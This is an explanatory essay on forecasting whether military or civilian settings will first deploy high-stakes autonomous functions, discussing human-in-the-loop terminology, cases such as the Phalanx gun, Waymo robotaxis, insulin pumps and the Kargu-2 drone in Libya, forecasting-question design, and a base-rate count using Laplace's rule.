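# Forecasting Whether Military or Civilian Settings Will Deploy High-Stakes Autonomy First

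## High-stakes autonomy and the dispute over who adopts it first

High-stakes autonomy means letting a machine carry out a task, from sensing to action, without a person approving each action, when a wrong action could kill someone or cause irreversible damage. Examples include firing a gun, braking a car and dosing a drug. Navies, carmakers and medical device makers have already automated some such functions. Researchers disagree about whether the next one will be automated first in military or civilian settings. The answer affects who should write the safety rules, because the two settings have different regulators and tolerate different numbers of mistakes.

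The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, first went to sea in 1980. It automatically detects an incoming missile or aircraft, evaluates the threat, tracks it, opens fire and checks whether the target is destroyed, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, and by September 2026 it was doing so in 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Automated pumps for people with diabetes deliver insulin, which can kill if the dose is too high. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin, including while the wearer sleeps.

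### Human in, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role in autonomous systems come from the debate about weapons. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes three positions a person can have relative to the "loop" from sensing to action. With a human in the loop, the machine does its part, then waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene.

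Whether human supervisors are on the loop or out of it depends on how much time they have to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the people supervising an automatic missile defence may be too late to prevent a wrong shot, although they can still stop the next one. For that first shot they are out of the loop, even if the manual describes them as on it.

Scharre and Horowitz also hold that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A land mine and a toaster both run with a human out of the loop, and what separates them is the thing they do. Anti-lock brakes work without the driver's approval in a car that the driver otherwise controls. The same machine can therefore occupy several positions at once:

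| Machine | Function | The person's part | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Aiming and firing | Crew watches and can halt the gun | On the loop |
| Waymo car | Emergency braking | Passenger has no time to react | Out of the loop |
| Waymo car | Choosing the destination | Passenger chooses | In the loop |
| Insulin pump | Background dose at night | Wearer sleeps unless an alarm sounds | Out of the loop |
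| Insulin pump (most models) | Dose for a meal | Wearer enters the meal | In the loop |

A weapon can also fall into more than one category. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot decides which aircraft to attack and releases the missile, so a human is in the loop for that decision. The missile then switches on its own radar and computes its course, so the human is out of the loop for the steering.

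Much of the argument about drones depends on the same distinction between terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen, and target selection, in which the machine picks which object or person to strike. The Pentagon reserves the term "autonomous weapon" for systems that both select and engage targets once an operator has switched them on, including those an operator can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

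A forecast of deployment has to consider whether a system is allowed to act alone, not just whether it can. The Altius, a drone from the American defence company Anduril, can execute a whole mission on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* uses the case to argue that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its engineering.

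Some lawyers would abandon the idea of a human "in the loop" altogether. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that it suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for today's more complex ones. The US military's experience with Maven, a system that helps staff find and process targets, lends this argument some support. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an official's figures of fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once the language model Claude was added. The last figure amounts to one target every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share that work, but at such a pace a person's approval may involve less judgment than "in the loop" suggests. Describing human control one function at a time keeps the vocabulary usable, but it doesn't settle how much thought goes into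 each approval.

### Why the military might go first

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. The missile had come within a nautical mile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of one Houthi cruise missile at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which leaves about five seconds for the last 1.6 kilometres. That is too short to ask an officer a question and get an answer, whatever mode the crew had chosen. Scharre and Horowitz found that, for this reason, at least 30 countries already had or were developing defences in which the machine fires under human supervision.

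Speed alone does not favour the military, though. An airbag has far less time to act than a Phalanx, and it opens without the driver's approval. Jamming is a more specifically military reason to adopt autonomy. Radio interference is a main defence against drones in Ukraine, Steckler writes, and losing the link matters much less to a drone that navigates and decides on board. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones that keeps a drone on its target after communication fails. Russia may have gone further. Just Security recounts Ukrainian intelligence reports that the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, select and strike a target with no operator involved.

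Jamming has other remedies, however. Steckler notes that a growing number of drones in Ukraine are connected to the pilot by a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. And a drone that loses its link needs only terminal guidance to finish the attack. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons required that, if contact was lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not attack targets that no operator had selected. So jamming is a strong reason to automate the last stretch of an attack but a weaker one to automate target selection.

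Armed forces also accept losses that would shut down a civilian service. If an expendable drone misses, the military can send another, but a robotaxi company may lose its licence if one of its cars hits a pedestrian. Steckler grants that civilian vehicles may face stricter safety requirements than military ones, but he expects reliability to be harder to achieve in combat because a war zone is less predictable than the busiest junction. Tolerance for losses could therefore speed up military adoption, while the difficulty of the task could slow it down.

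Competition with rivals may also push militaries to adopt autonomy sooner. Wilson (2019), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in unmanned vehicles*, quoted an American supplier who feared that Russia and China, with less concern for safety, would get ahead. Wood and colleagues suggest that as combat speeds up, commanders may start to see the person who approves each step as a bottleneck. Legal limits are weaker than many people assume. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement. Just Security reports that more than a decade of international talks has not produced the binding ban that the United Nations wanted by 2026.

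### Why civilians might go first

The argument that civilian settings will deploy high-stakes autonomy first rests on the size of the civilian economy, and its best example is the driverless car. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the modern effort with a series of prize races. Wilson recounts that no entrant finished the 2004 desert course, but in 2007 four cars completed a 60-mile urban course within the six-hour limit. Then the programme ended and industry took over. *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), a chapter from the London policy institute Chatham House that first appeared in 2017, reports that within a decade companies were close to selling driverless cars, while military ground vehicles had made very little progress.

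The Chatham House chapter forecast that the average American would probably have a driverless vehicle before soldiers on the battlefield did, because commercial companies had more money and were attracting the engineers. Between 2014 and 2016 the car industry spent three times as much on research and development as aerospace and defence did, and defence spent only about 15 per cent as much as information and communication companies. Engineers moved to the better-funded commercial companies. Google bought Boston Dynamics, once the leading military robotics company in the United States, in 2013, and Uber hired 40 roboticists from a single centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015.

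The forecast that civilians would have self-driving vehicles before the military has held up fairly well, at least if being able to hail one counts as having one. The spending figures behind it are looser evidence, because they cover whole industries and only a small part of either total went on autonomy. The forecast also covers only driving. In missile defence, the military had a machine that chose its own targets decades before anyone could hail a driverless taxi.

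Chatham House's account of the technology helps explain the split. Machines do best where they can keep an accurate model of their surroundings and little is uncertain. A drone in open sky needs maps, height limits and a radar, whereas a car has to predict every cyclist and pedestrian nearby. A fast object closing on a warship at sea presents a problem more like the drone's. Wilson quotes Sean Baity, an engineer at the defence manufacturer Textron, who drew a similar conclusion in 2019. Baity expected commercial industry to drive progress, and full autonomy to appear first where it was unlikely to hurt anyone, such as under water or in space. On that view, a task's surroundings may be a better predictor of when it becomes autonomous than whether its owner is military or civilian.

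Civilian systems also get more practice. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. Nearly half its miles there carry no passenger, but they still add driving experience, even though they are bad for business. A warship's crew may go a whole deployment without seeing a hostile missile. War narrows the gap. Russia and Ukraine produce millions of unmanned systems a year, by Steckler's account, but pilots still control most of them, so the flights yield more experience of human flying than of machine decisions.

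Military buyers are slow as well. The US Navy successfully tested the X-47 at sea as an autonomous strike aircraft, but Chatham House notes that the Navy then planned to use it as a refuelling tanker, at a time when many officers would accept drones only in supporting roles. Approvals are still a problem in 2026, even for weapons that the Pentagon badly wants. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform its historically lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

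### Two theories of adoption

Michael Horowitz, the co-author of the 2015 paper on weapon autonomy and a former Pentagon official, offers a general explanation for such delays in his adoption-capacity theory. It holds that how quickly a military adopts an innovation depends on the innovation's cost and on how much the organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons required comparatively little reorganisation, so the main barrier was their very high cost. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it requires a group to rebuild its recruitment and tactics, and some well-established armed groups never adopted it. The theory predicts that militaries will be quick to adopt an autonomous gun that fits onto an existing ship with an existing crew, and slow to adopt cheap autonomous drones that require new careers, training and doctrine. The Pentagon is now trying to order that second kind of change. Vincent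 (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drone warfare is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the services were to receive direction on career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. A new command would not show that anyone had let a machine choose targets, but if the theory is right, the new career fields will matter more than the drone budget.

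The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's gains from a technology depend on what happens after its invention. He uses the term "innovation fallacy" for the assumption that the country that makes a breakthrough will also get the benefit. In Steckler's summary, invention alone does not give a state a transformative military advantage; the state must also be able to spread the technology. Spreading a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing takes many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt it to thousands of separate jobs, and a few brilliant laboratories cannot substitute for them. The driverless car fits the pattern, since the Pentagon paid for the races and civilian companies built the service. Ding's argument is about national power, so it has to be stretched somewhat to cover a contest between military and civilian settings inside one country.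 Applied that way, it favours civilians for everyday use, because they have the larger pool of engineers. It hardly applies to a single drone strike in a war, which needs one willing unit and a working prototype.

### From the dispute to a forecast

A forecaster has to start by defining "first", because a single use, official permission and everyday practice can each come first in a different setting. The forecaster can then count how often each setting came first in a set of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class, and take a starting probability from that count.

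To adjust that starting point, the forecaster first estimates how much error each setting will accept, using the break-even error ratio. This is the highest machine error rate, as a multiple of the human rate, at which handing over the task is still worthwhile. The forecaster then estimates approval time, from a working prototype to official permission for regular use, because a buyer that tolerates more error may still deploy later if its purchasing process takes ten years. War can change both quantities at once, so the forecaster considers it next. After checking how far autonomy has already advanced in cars, aircraft and medicine, the forecaster combines these findings into an estimate of each setting's chance per year of crossing a given threshold. Comparing the two annual rates gives the odds of which setting goes first. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using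 software tools, come last because they have the shortest record, and a forecast about them has to rely mostly on figures from older machines.

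## Stating the question so that it can be settled

Experts disagree about whether any army has deployed an autonomous weapon, although they are looking at much the same weapons. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, found no publicly acknowledged deployment of a fully autonomous one. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) treats autonomous weapons as already in the field. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a middle position. Its 2021 statement, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described such weapons as already in use, but mostly against military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision.

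The disagreement is largely over the words "autonomous" and "deployed". A forecaster has to define both in advance, or each side will be able to claim afterwards that it was right.

### Three thresholds for "first"

First use means that a machine has performed the function once in a real situation where a mistake could have killed someone. A trial on a real battlefield counts, but a trial on a firing range does not. Authorised service means that a regulator, a defence ministry or some other responsible body has given standing permission. Routine service means that the machine has become the normal way to do the task. The only evidence of a first use may be a witness or a computer log, whereas authorised service normally leaves a document, and routine service shows up in statistics.

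Civilian airbags were in use before the military's Phalanx, but the Phalanx reached routine service first, so the answer depends on which threshold the question uses. Airbags qualify as high-stakes because they can kill, and they did kill some children in low-speed crashes in the 1990s. General Motors sold roughly 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, several years before the Phalanx went to sea in 1980, but few buyers wanted them and the company dropped the option. The Phalanx became standard on American warships during the 1980s, while US law did not require airbags in every new car until the 1998 model year.

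Drones that choose human targets may have passed the threshold of first use but not that of official fielding. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays a Ukrainian developer's account of a 2024 battlefield test. If the account is true, the test would amount to a first use, but Ukraine officially fields no such weapon.

Routine service is also better measured by the share of a task that is automated than by the number of automated actions, since a raw count favours whichever task people do most often. Waymo's cars are far ahead of the Phalanx gun by count, because the gun may go years without firing at an enemy. But the Phalanx is ahead by share, because most Californians still drive themselves while a warship's last defence against a missile is usually automatic.

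As the Altius drone showed, owning a machine does not mean letting it act alone. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of military systems as in development, demonstrated or deployed. It lists the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, as deployed, which would be correct even if a soldier had steered every one of them by hand. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them, but its selection does not show whether marines may let it fire without approval.

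### Why compare functions and not sectors

The military runs payroll software and civilians run nuclear power stations, so the question of which sector as a whole will deploy high-stakes autonomy first has no clear answer. Wood and colleagues argue that in debates over "military AI", a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system and its use. The ICRC did this for weapons when it proposed examining the "critical functions" of an attack, an approach that the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) recommends over asking whether a human is in the loop. Air University's writers correctly add that autonomy is a spectrum, but a forecast needs a yes-or-no outcome, which is easier to define for one function than for a whole machine.

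The functions also have to carry similar stakes. Comparing the deployment dates of a robot vacuum cleaner and an automatic gun would teach us little about how the two settings treat danger. One way to match functions is by the harm a mistake can do and who bears it. A Phalanx that fires at the wrong aircraft and a driverless car that fails to brake can each kill a stranger who never agreed to the risk. An insulin pump endangers its wearer, who did agree, so a closer military match is the software that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when its pilot has blacked out.

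One objection to matching military and civilian functions by their mistakes is that a weapon kills even when it works as intended. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it believes a machine should not make the decision to kill, however accurate it is. That may well be the more important moral question, but a forecast should treat it as a reason why permission might come late. If it were part of the matching rule, no civilian function could be compared with a weapon.

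### Landmines, homing missiles and the time to stop

If the question is which setting was ever first to deploy high-stakes autonomy, the answer depends on whether traps count. A landmine kills without anyone's approval, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics of the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon think it might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. If mines count, the military deployed high-stakes autonomy centuries ago. But civilians also have a long history with such devices. English landowners guarded their woods against poachers with spring guns, which fired when somebody touched a wire, until Parliament outlawed most of them in 1827.

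Simmons-Edler and colleagues would solve this by singling out weapons that cannot work without machine learning. Their rule excludes landmines and probably the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that circles for up to nine hours and dives onto any radar it detects. The drawbacks for forecasters are that the rule also covers software that only advises a human commander, and that outsiders would have to know what kind of code a weapon runs.

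Homing missiles such as the AMRAAM raise a different problem because they steer themselves but the pilot chooses the target. Gubrud (2015) pointed out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempted weapons it classed as "semi-autonomous" from its special certification, even those meant to kill people. Developers therefore had a reason to prefer that label, and a forecaster should not rely on it. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), goes further and places both air defences and heat-seeking missiles below true autonomy, even with no human in or on the loop. That classification groups the Phalanx, which chooses its own targets, with missiles that only pursue a target chosen for them.

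A more useful test is whether anyone can still stop the act when the victim is chosen. The pilot with the heat-seeking missile knows which aircraft it will chase and can decide not to fire. The soldier who buries a mine does not know who will step on it and will not be there to intervene. By this test, the mine is autonomous, while the missile is autonomous only in its steering. The Harpy is also autonomous, because its crew chooses an area and a type of target but not the particular radar.

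The test also covers vetoes. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts set out five levels of human control. From most control to least, a person deliberates over each target, picks from a list of targets, approves a target the system has found, has a limited time to veto it, or has no direct part. They class the time-limited veto as "on the loop". As with missile defence, that holds only if there is enough time. A minute with a clear picture of the target leaves a person in control, but two seconds does not. Similarly, a driverless car's emergency braking is out of the loop even when remote staff advise the car on request, because they cannot act in time to prevent a wrong stop.

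### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that high-stakes autonomy arrived first in the military comes from Libya. In spring 2020 the country's UN-recognised government, with Turkish help, was pushing back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that, after the government announced an offensive on 27 March, supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

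News outlets went further than the panel. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone choosing its own targets had attacked soldiers, before adding "if confirmed". Connecticut Public (2021) was more careful and reported that the panel had not explicitly claimed any deaths.

The panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 attack, and it listed the drone's transfer to Libya as identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. Its use of "or" left unclear which weapons had hit which targets. It described drones that could attack without a link to their operator, but did not establish that the link was off during any attack. Its annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic, and its sources for the wider campaign included confidential military contacts and social media commentary.

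Even careful readers misread the panel's reference to casualties. An article in The Verge that Rešlová reprints, written to correct the excitement, says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones. The panel used that phrase for the Pantsir air-defence systems, which were vehicles armed with missiles.

STM denied that the drone had acted alone, stating that the operator fully performs the Kargu-2's missions (quoted in Bode and Watts 2023, on the ICRC's blog). Bode and Watts also found that before the UN report appeared, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". In a later press release, STM called a new version of the Kargu "fully autonomous" but also described a field test in which it made its final dive "under operator control".

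Analysts who read the same paragraphs reached different conclusions. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told The Verge that the panel "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. He was more guarded in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), saying that the drone could attack by itself but nobody knew whether it had. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that it could have been used that way, but noted that howitzers and long-range missiles took part in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute any casualty to one weapon. UNIDIR thought the drones might simply have locked onto moving objects through their cameras, as older weapons do.

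In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu argued that the debate over a first death was misguided, because many munitions already strike people with no human involved at that moment. He argued that what matters in law is whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and spare those who were wounded or surrendering. Lawyers therefore have good reason to drop the question, but a forecaster still needs to know whether the event happened. On this evidence, the Kargu-2 very probably reached Libya and probably attacked Haftar's forces, but whether it chose a target by itself is unknown.

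Any later claim will face the same difficulties. The Kargu-2's two modes differ in software, so, as Kallenborn told The Verge, the drone looks the same from the ground in either mode. A drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, as Small Wars Journal notes. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to journalists, and governments may keep their rules of engagement secret. Some military firsts can therefore go unreported, while others are reported though they never happened. Civilian firsts are easier to date, because a company that wants to carry passengers without a driver usually needs a permit and wants publicity.

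### A model question

A workable question would be: which setting, military or civilian, will first put a new high-stakes autonomous function into authorised service? The possible answers are "military", "civilian" and "neither". The terms would be these:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A machine performs a high-stakes function that was not on a list, published on the opening day, of functions that some government already lets machines perform alone. Nobody can stop a mistake in time, meaning that no person sees what the machine is about to do with at least ten seconds left to prevent it. |
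| Threshold | A government body has given standing permission for use outside trials. A wartime waiver counts if it covers a whole system and more than one mission. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2031, for a question that opens on 1 January 2027. |
| Evidence | The permission itself, or an official audit, court record or sworn testimony that confirms it. Statements by manufacturers and unnamed officials are not enough. |
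| Disputed claims | A claim without such evidence at the deadline counts as not having happened. If proof appears within two years, the judge corrects the answer and uses the date of the permission. |

The list of existing functions saves the judge from ruling on boundary cases. It would include mines that explode when stepped on, drones that hunt radars, guns that shoot down missiles, and driverless taxis in cities. Expanding to another city or introducing a new model of gun would not count as a new function. The list would leave out autonomous systems that search an area and attack the people they find, unless someone could show that a government already permitted them.

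The ten-second limit is arbitrary but roughly right, since a gun crew may have only five seconds. The rule on evidence is a more serious problem because it favours civilian deployments, whose permits are usually public, and the two-year correction only partly fixes this. A forecaster should therefore give two forecasts, one for what will happen and one for how the question will be settled. For example, someone who thinks it as likely as not that the Kargu-2 chose its own targets should still expect this judge to answer "no" in that case.

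Questions on forecasting platforms have mostly avoided one of these problems but run into another. *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, has a clear deadline and a dramatic event. Its 124 forecasters put the chance at 38 per cent before it closed. The question then had to wait for someone to settle it, which is difficult because assassins rarely disclose their methods.

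A second Metaculus question (2025) concerns when a G-20 member will "field" lethal AI weapons that need no human in the loop. The median date among its 17 forecasters was May 2031, with half the probability between April 2029 and July 2037. The word "field" could mean buying the weapons, authorizing their use or using them in battle. The word "AI" also matters, because without it a Phalanx in automatic mode might have resolved the question in 1980. The limit to G-20 countries may exclude the earliest adopters, which UNIDIR expects to be those willing to use unreliable weapons rather than the rich, cautious states that lead the technology. Libya is not in the G-20, so even a proven attack by Libyan forces would not have counted.

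The RAND Forecasting Initiative wrote the question that is easiest to settle. It asked whether the US military would, within four quarters, acknowledge having used an autonomous drone to identify and attack a human target. It used the ICRC's definition and required a statement from someone authorized to make one. This avoids arguments over evidence such as wreckage and brochures, but a secret strike would leave the answer at "no", so the question becomes whether officials will disclose a strike. None of these three questions includes a civilian function, so anyone who wants to compare the settings also has to write a civilian question with the same threshold and standard of evidence.

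## Counting which setting came first in the past

To set a starting probability for the model question, a forecaster needs a list of past cases and a rule for dating them. The list below has twelve high-stakes functions that machines were performing in regular service by the end of 2019. The dates mark authorised service, or the closest equivalent in the public record.

| Function | Year | First setting | What the date marks |
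|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo that homes on propeller noise | 1943 | Military | German and American navies both begin using one |
| Automatic aircraft landing | 1963 or 1968 | Disputed | US carriers in 1963, airliners in 1968 |
| Car airbag | Mid-1970s | Civilian | General Motors sells it as an option |
| Tank defence that fires at incoming rockets | 1978 | Military | Soviet Drozd system |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | 1980 | Military | Phalanx on USS Coral Sea |
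| Driverless metro | 1983 | Civilian | Lille, France |
| Ship's missile system in fully automatic mode | 1983 | Military | First US cruiser with the Aegis system |
| Implanted defibrillator | 1985 | Civilian | US approval, five years after the first patient |
| Drone that hunts radars | About 1990 | Military | Israel's Harpy |
| Fighter jet that pulls itself out of a dive | 2014 | Military | US Air Force F-16s |
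| Pump that adjusts background insulin | 2016 | Civilian | US approval |
| Software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease | 2018 | Civilian | US approval |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. The Phalanx date comes from the U.S. Navy. We have only a range for the Harpy, because *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), places the first generation of such weapons in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Aegis date is the year the cruiser Ticonderoga joined the fleet, but crews may not have been allowed to use the fully automatic mode until later. The metro date depends on what counts as a metro, because a small driverless shuttle had carried passengers at Tampa airport since 1971.

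The acoustic homing torpedo is a borderline case. It carried underwater microphones and steered towards the loudest propeller, so German submarines had orders to dive and go quiet after firing one, in case it turned back towards them. An American crew dropped its version on a particular submarine, so a person had chosen the target, but a German captain who fired at a convoy could not be sure which ship the torpedo would follow. SIPRI considers it debatable whether guided munitions are autonomous weapons.

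### How a Phalanx, an airliner and a defibrillator decide

The Phalanx's radar measures an object's position and speed. According to SIPRI, the computer then checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed lies between two limits that the crew can adjust. An object that passes all three checks is a target, and guns of this kind generally fire at the most imminent threat first. None of the checks identifies who launched the object. Larger missile defences often send out a radio challenge that friendly aircraft can answer, but this is uncommon on short-range guns. The Phalanx's radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer corrects the aim. At the Navy's figure of 4,500 rounds a minute, a full magazine of 1,550 lasts about 20 seconds.

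The crew may have only about five seconds, so no one approves the shot. The captain gives approval earlier, when the crew switches on the automatic mode. SIPRI found the same arrangement in most weapons that can attack by themselves. Of 154 systems with some automated targeting, 49 could attack targets without a person's direct involvement. Most of those protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and crews used the automatic mode only when they would otherwise have been too slow.

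An airliner lands itself by following two radio beams, one for the centre line of the runway and one for the angle of descent. The descent beam becomes unreliable near the ground, so early systems stopped using it at about 200 feet and held the descent of the previous few seconds. At about 50 feet, a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground, triggers the system to raise the nose and soften the touchdown. Charnley's *Blind Landing* describes an early British system that also used a magnetic cable for guidance in the final stage. The Trident, a British airliner for fog-prone routes, had three autopilot channels working in parallel. If the output of one differed from that of the other two, it was disconnected.

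When visibility is poor, the pilot doesn't steer because the runway comes into view too late to correct the aircraft's course. At 180 knots an aircraft covers about 300 feet a second, and a small correction takes about ten seconds, or 3,000 feet. On a normal approach, an aircraft 300 feet up is 6,000 feet from touchdown, which leaves room for a correction, but at 100 feet up it is only 2,000 feet away. A pilot who first sees the runway at that point can abandon the landing but can't fix it. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) reports that Trident captains still had to see the runway from at least 100 feet to monitor the machine, which kept them on the loop. *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, by Brown and Gurney, reports the accepted view that in visibility below 400 metres an aircraft needed an automatic system that could keep working after a fault.

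The US Navy was also working on automatic landing. The carrier's radar tracked the aircraft, and a computer on the ship sent corrections to the aircraft's autopilot. Thomason (2011), who writes on the history of naval aircraft, explains that the computer factored in the ship's motion for the last 12 seconds and stopped sending corrections a second or two before touchdown. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Today in Naval History* dates the first test to 12 August 1957, on USS Antietam. A naval chronology on HistoryCentral records the first fully automatic landings with production equipment on USS Midway on 13 June 1963, and the Navy certified the system that year.

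That was five years before regulators approved the French Caravelle airliner to land itself in thick fog, in December 1968. But the Navy's system depended on hundreds of vacuum tubes and often failed, and Thomason writes that it needed another round of development after the Midway landings. HistoryCentral's chronology dates the first operational hands-off landing with its successor to 24 June 1969, six months after the Caravelle's approval. A Trident had landed itself with paying passengers on board in June 1965. So the Navy was first to authorise automatic landing, but airlines were probably the first to rely on it. The two settings also shared equipment. The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* noted in March 1963 that new British airliners and a new military transport, the Belfast, already had the same equipment.

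The implanted defibrillator treats ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood. According to *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985), an early model gave a shock only if the heart was beating faster than a set rate and its electrical signal spent very little time at its resting level. A healthy heart's signal returns to rest between beats, but a fibrillating heart's rarely does. The device gave the first shock 10 to 30 seconds after the abnormal rhythm began and, if that failed, up to three more.

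A person in ventricular fibrillation loses consciousness within seconds and can't approve a shock. About two-thirds of these sudden deaths happen outside hospital, King-Rankine and colleagues note, so usually no doctor is present either. Mirowski invented the implantable defibrillator to protect high-risk patients "whenever and wherever they are stricken".

Many heart specialists opposed the idea. A large pacemaker company stopped Mirowski's project internally, according to *History of the implantable cardioverter–defibrillator in Germany*. *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8* reports that Bernard Lown, a leading cardiologist, argued in 1972 that the rare patients with frequent attacks were better off in a coronary care unit. The first implant was on 4 February 1980, 11 years after the research began. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* notes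 that the early devices could recognise and treat only fibrillation, and that doctors could not reprogram them.

At first, only patients who had survived at least two cardiac arrests could have a defibrillator. Among 37 early patients who received the device without other heart surgery, 75 per cent were alive after a year, against an estimated 45 per cent without it. The study had no control group, so the second figure is hypothetical. More than 300 people had received a defibrillator by May 1984, while it was still experimental. American regulators approved it in 1985, as *Long-Term Results After Senning and Mustard Operations for d-Transposition* mentions in passing. The defibrillator and the Phalanx were therefore first used in the same year, but the gun entered authorised service five years earlier.

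### The driverless races

Driverless taxis are not in the table because they opened to the public after 2019, but they are the clearest case of the military paying for a technology that civilians put into service first. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA held prize races to speed this up. In the 2004 race, over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, the best entrant covered a little over seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and a team from Stanford University won. The last race, in 2007, put the cars in a mock town with other traffic. Chatham House writes that even then driverless cars could only move slowly around closed courses, and they still had accidents.

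The agency awarded less than $6 million in prizes, although it also gave some teams development money. The US military spent far more on Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked teams of drones, ground robots and crewed vehicles. SIPRI reports that it spent $20 billion on the program between 2003 and 2009, then cancelled it because of cost overruns. Google started its own self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired engineers from the rival team at Carnegie Mellon. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. The armed forces had not come close to meeting the 2015 goal.

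Waymo's easier starting point was probably another reason. It could pick a sunny suburb with wide roads, map it in detail and drive only there, then expand one city at a time while earning fares and collecting driving data. An army needs a vehicle that can cross unmapped ground while an enemy tries to stop it, so the Pentagon had no similarly easy place to start that was also useful to it.

A forecaster therefore has to decide whether to count who funded a technology or who deployed it. The model question is about deployment, so driverless taxis would count as a civilian first. A forecast of who will fund the next breakthrough would need a different list, on which the military would have more firsts.

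### From a count to a probability

The table has six military firsts and five civilian ones, leaving out automatic landing. The military has seven of the twelve if the Navy gets credit for landing, and six if the airlines do.

Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. Suppose that the military goes first in some unknown share of cases, *p*, and that before looking at any evidence every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* cases with *s* military firsts, the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). The average of *p* under those weights, which is also the probability that the next case will be military, is

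(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the military came first and one in which civilians did. This matters most for short lists. If the military had come first in none of four cases, the raw share would give an absurd forecast of zero, while the rule gives 1/6, or 17 per cent.

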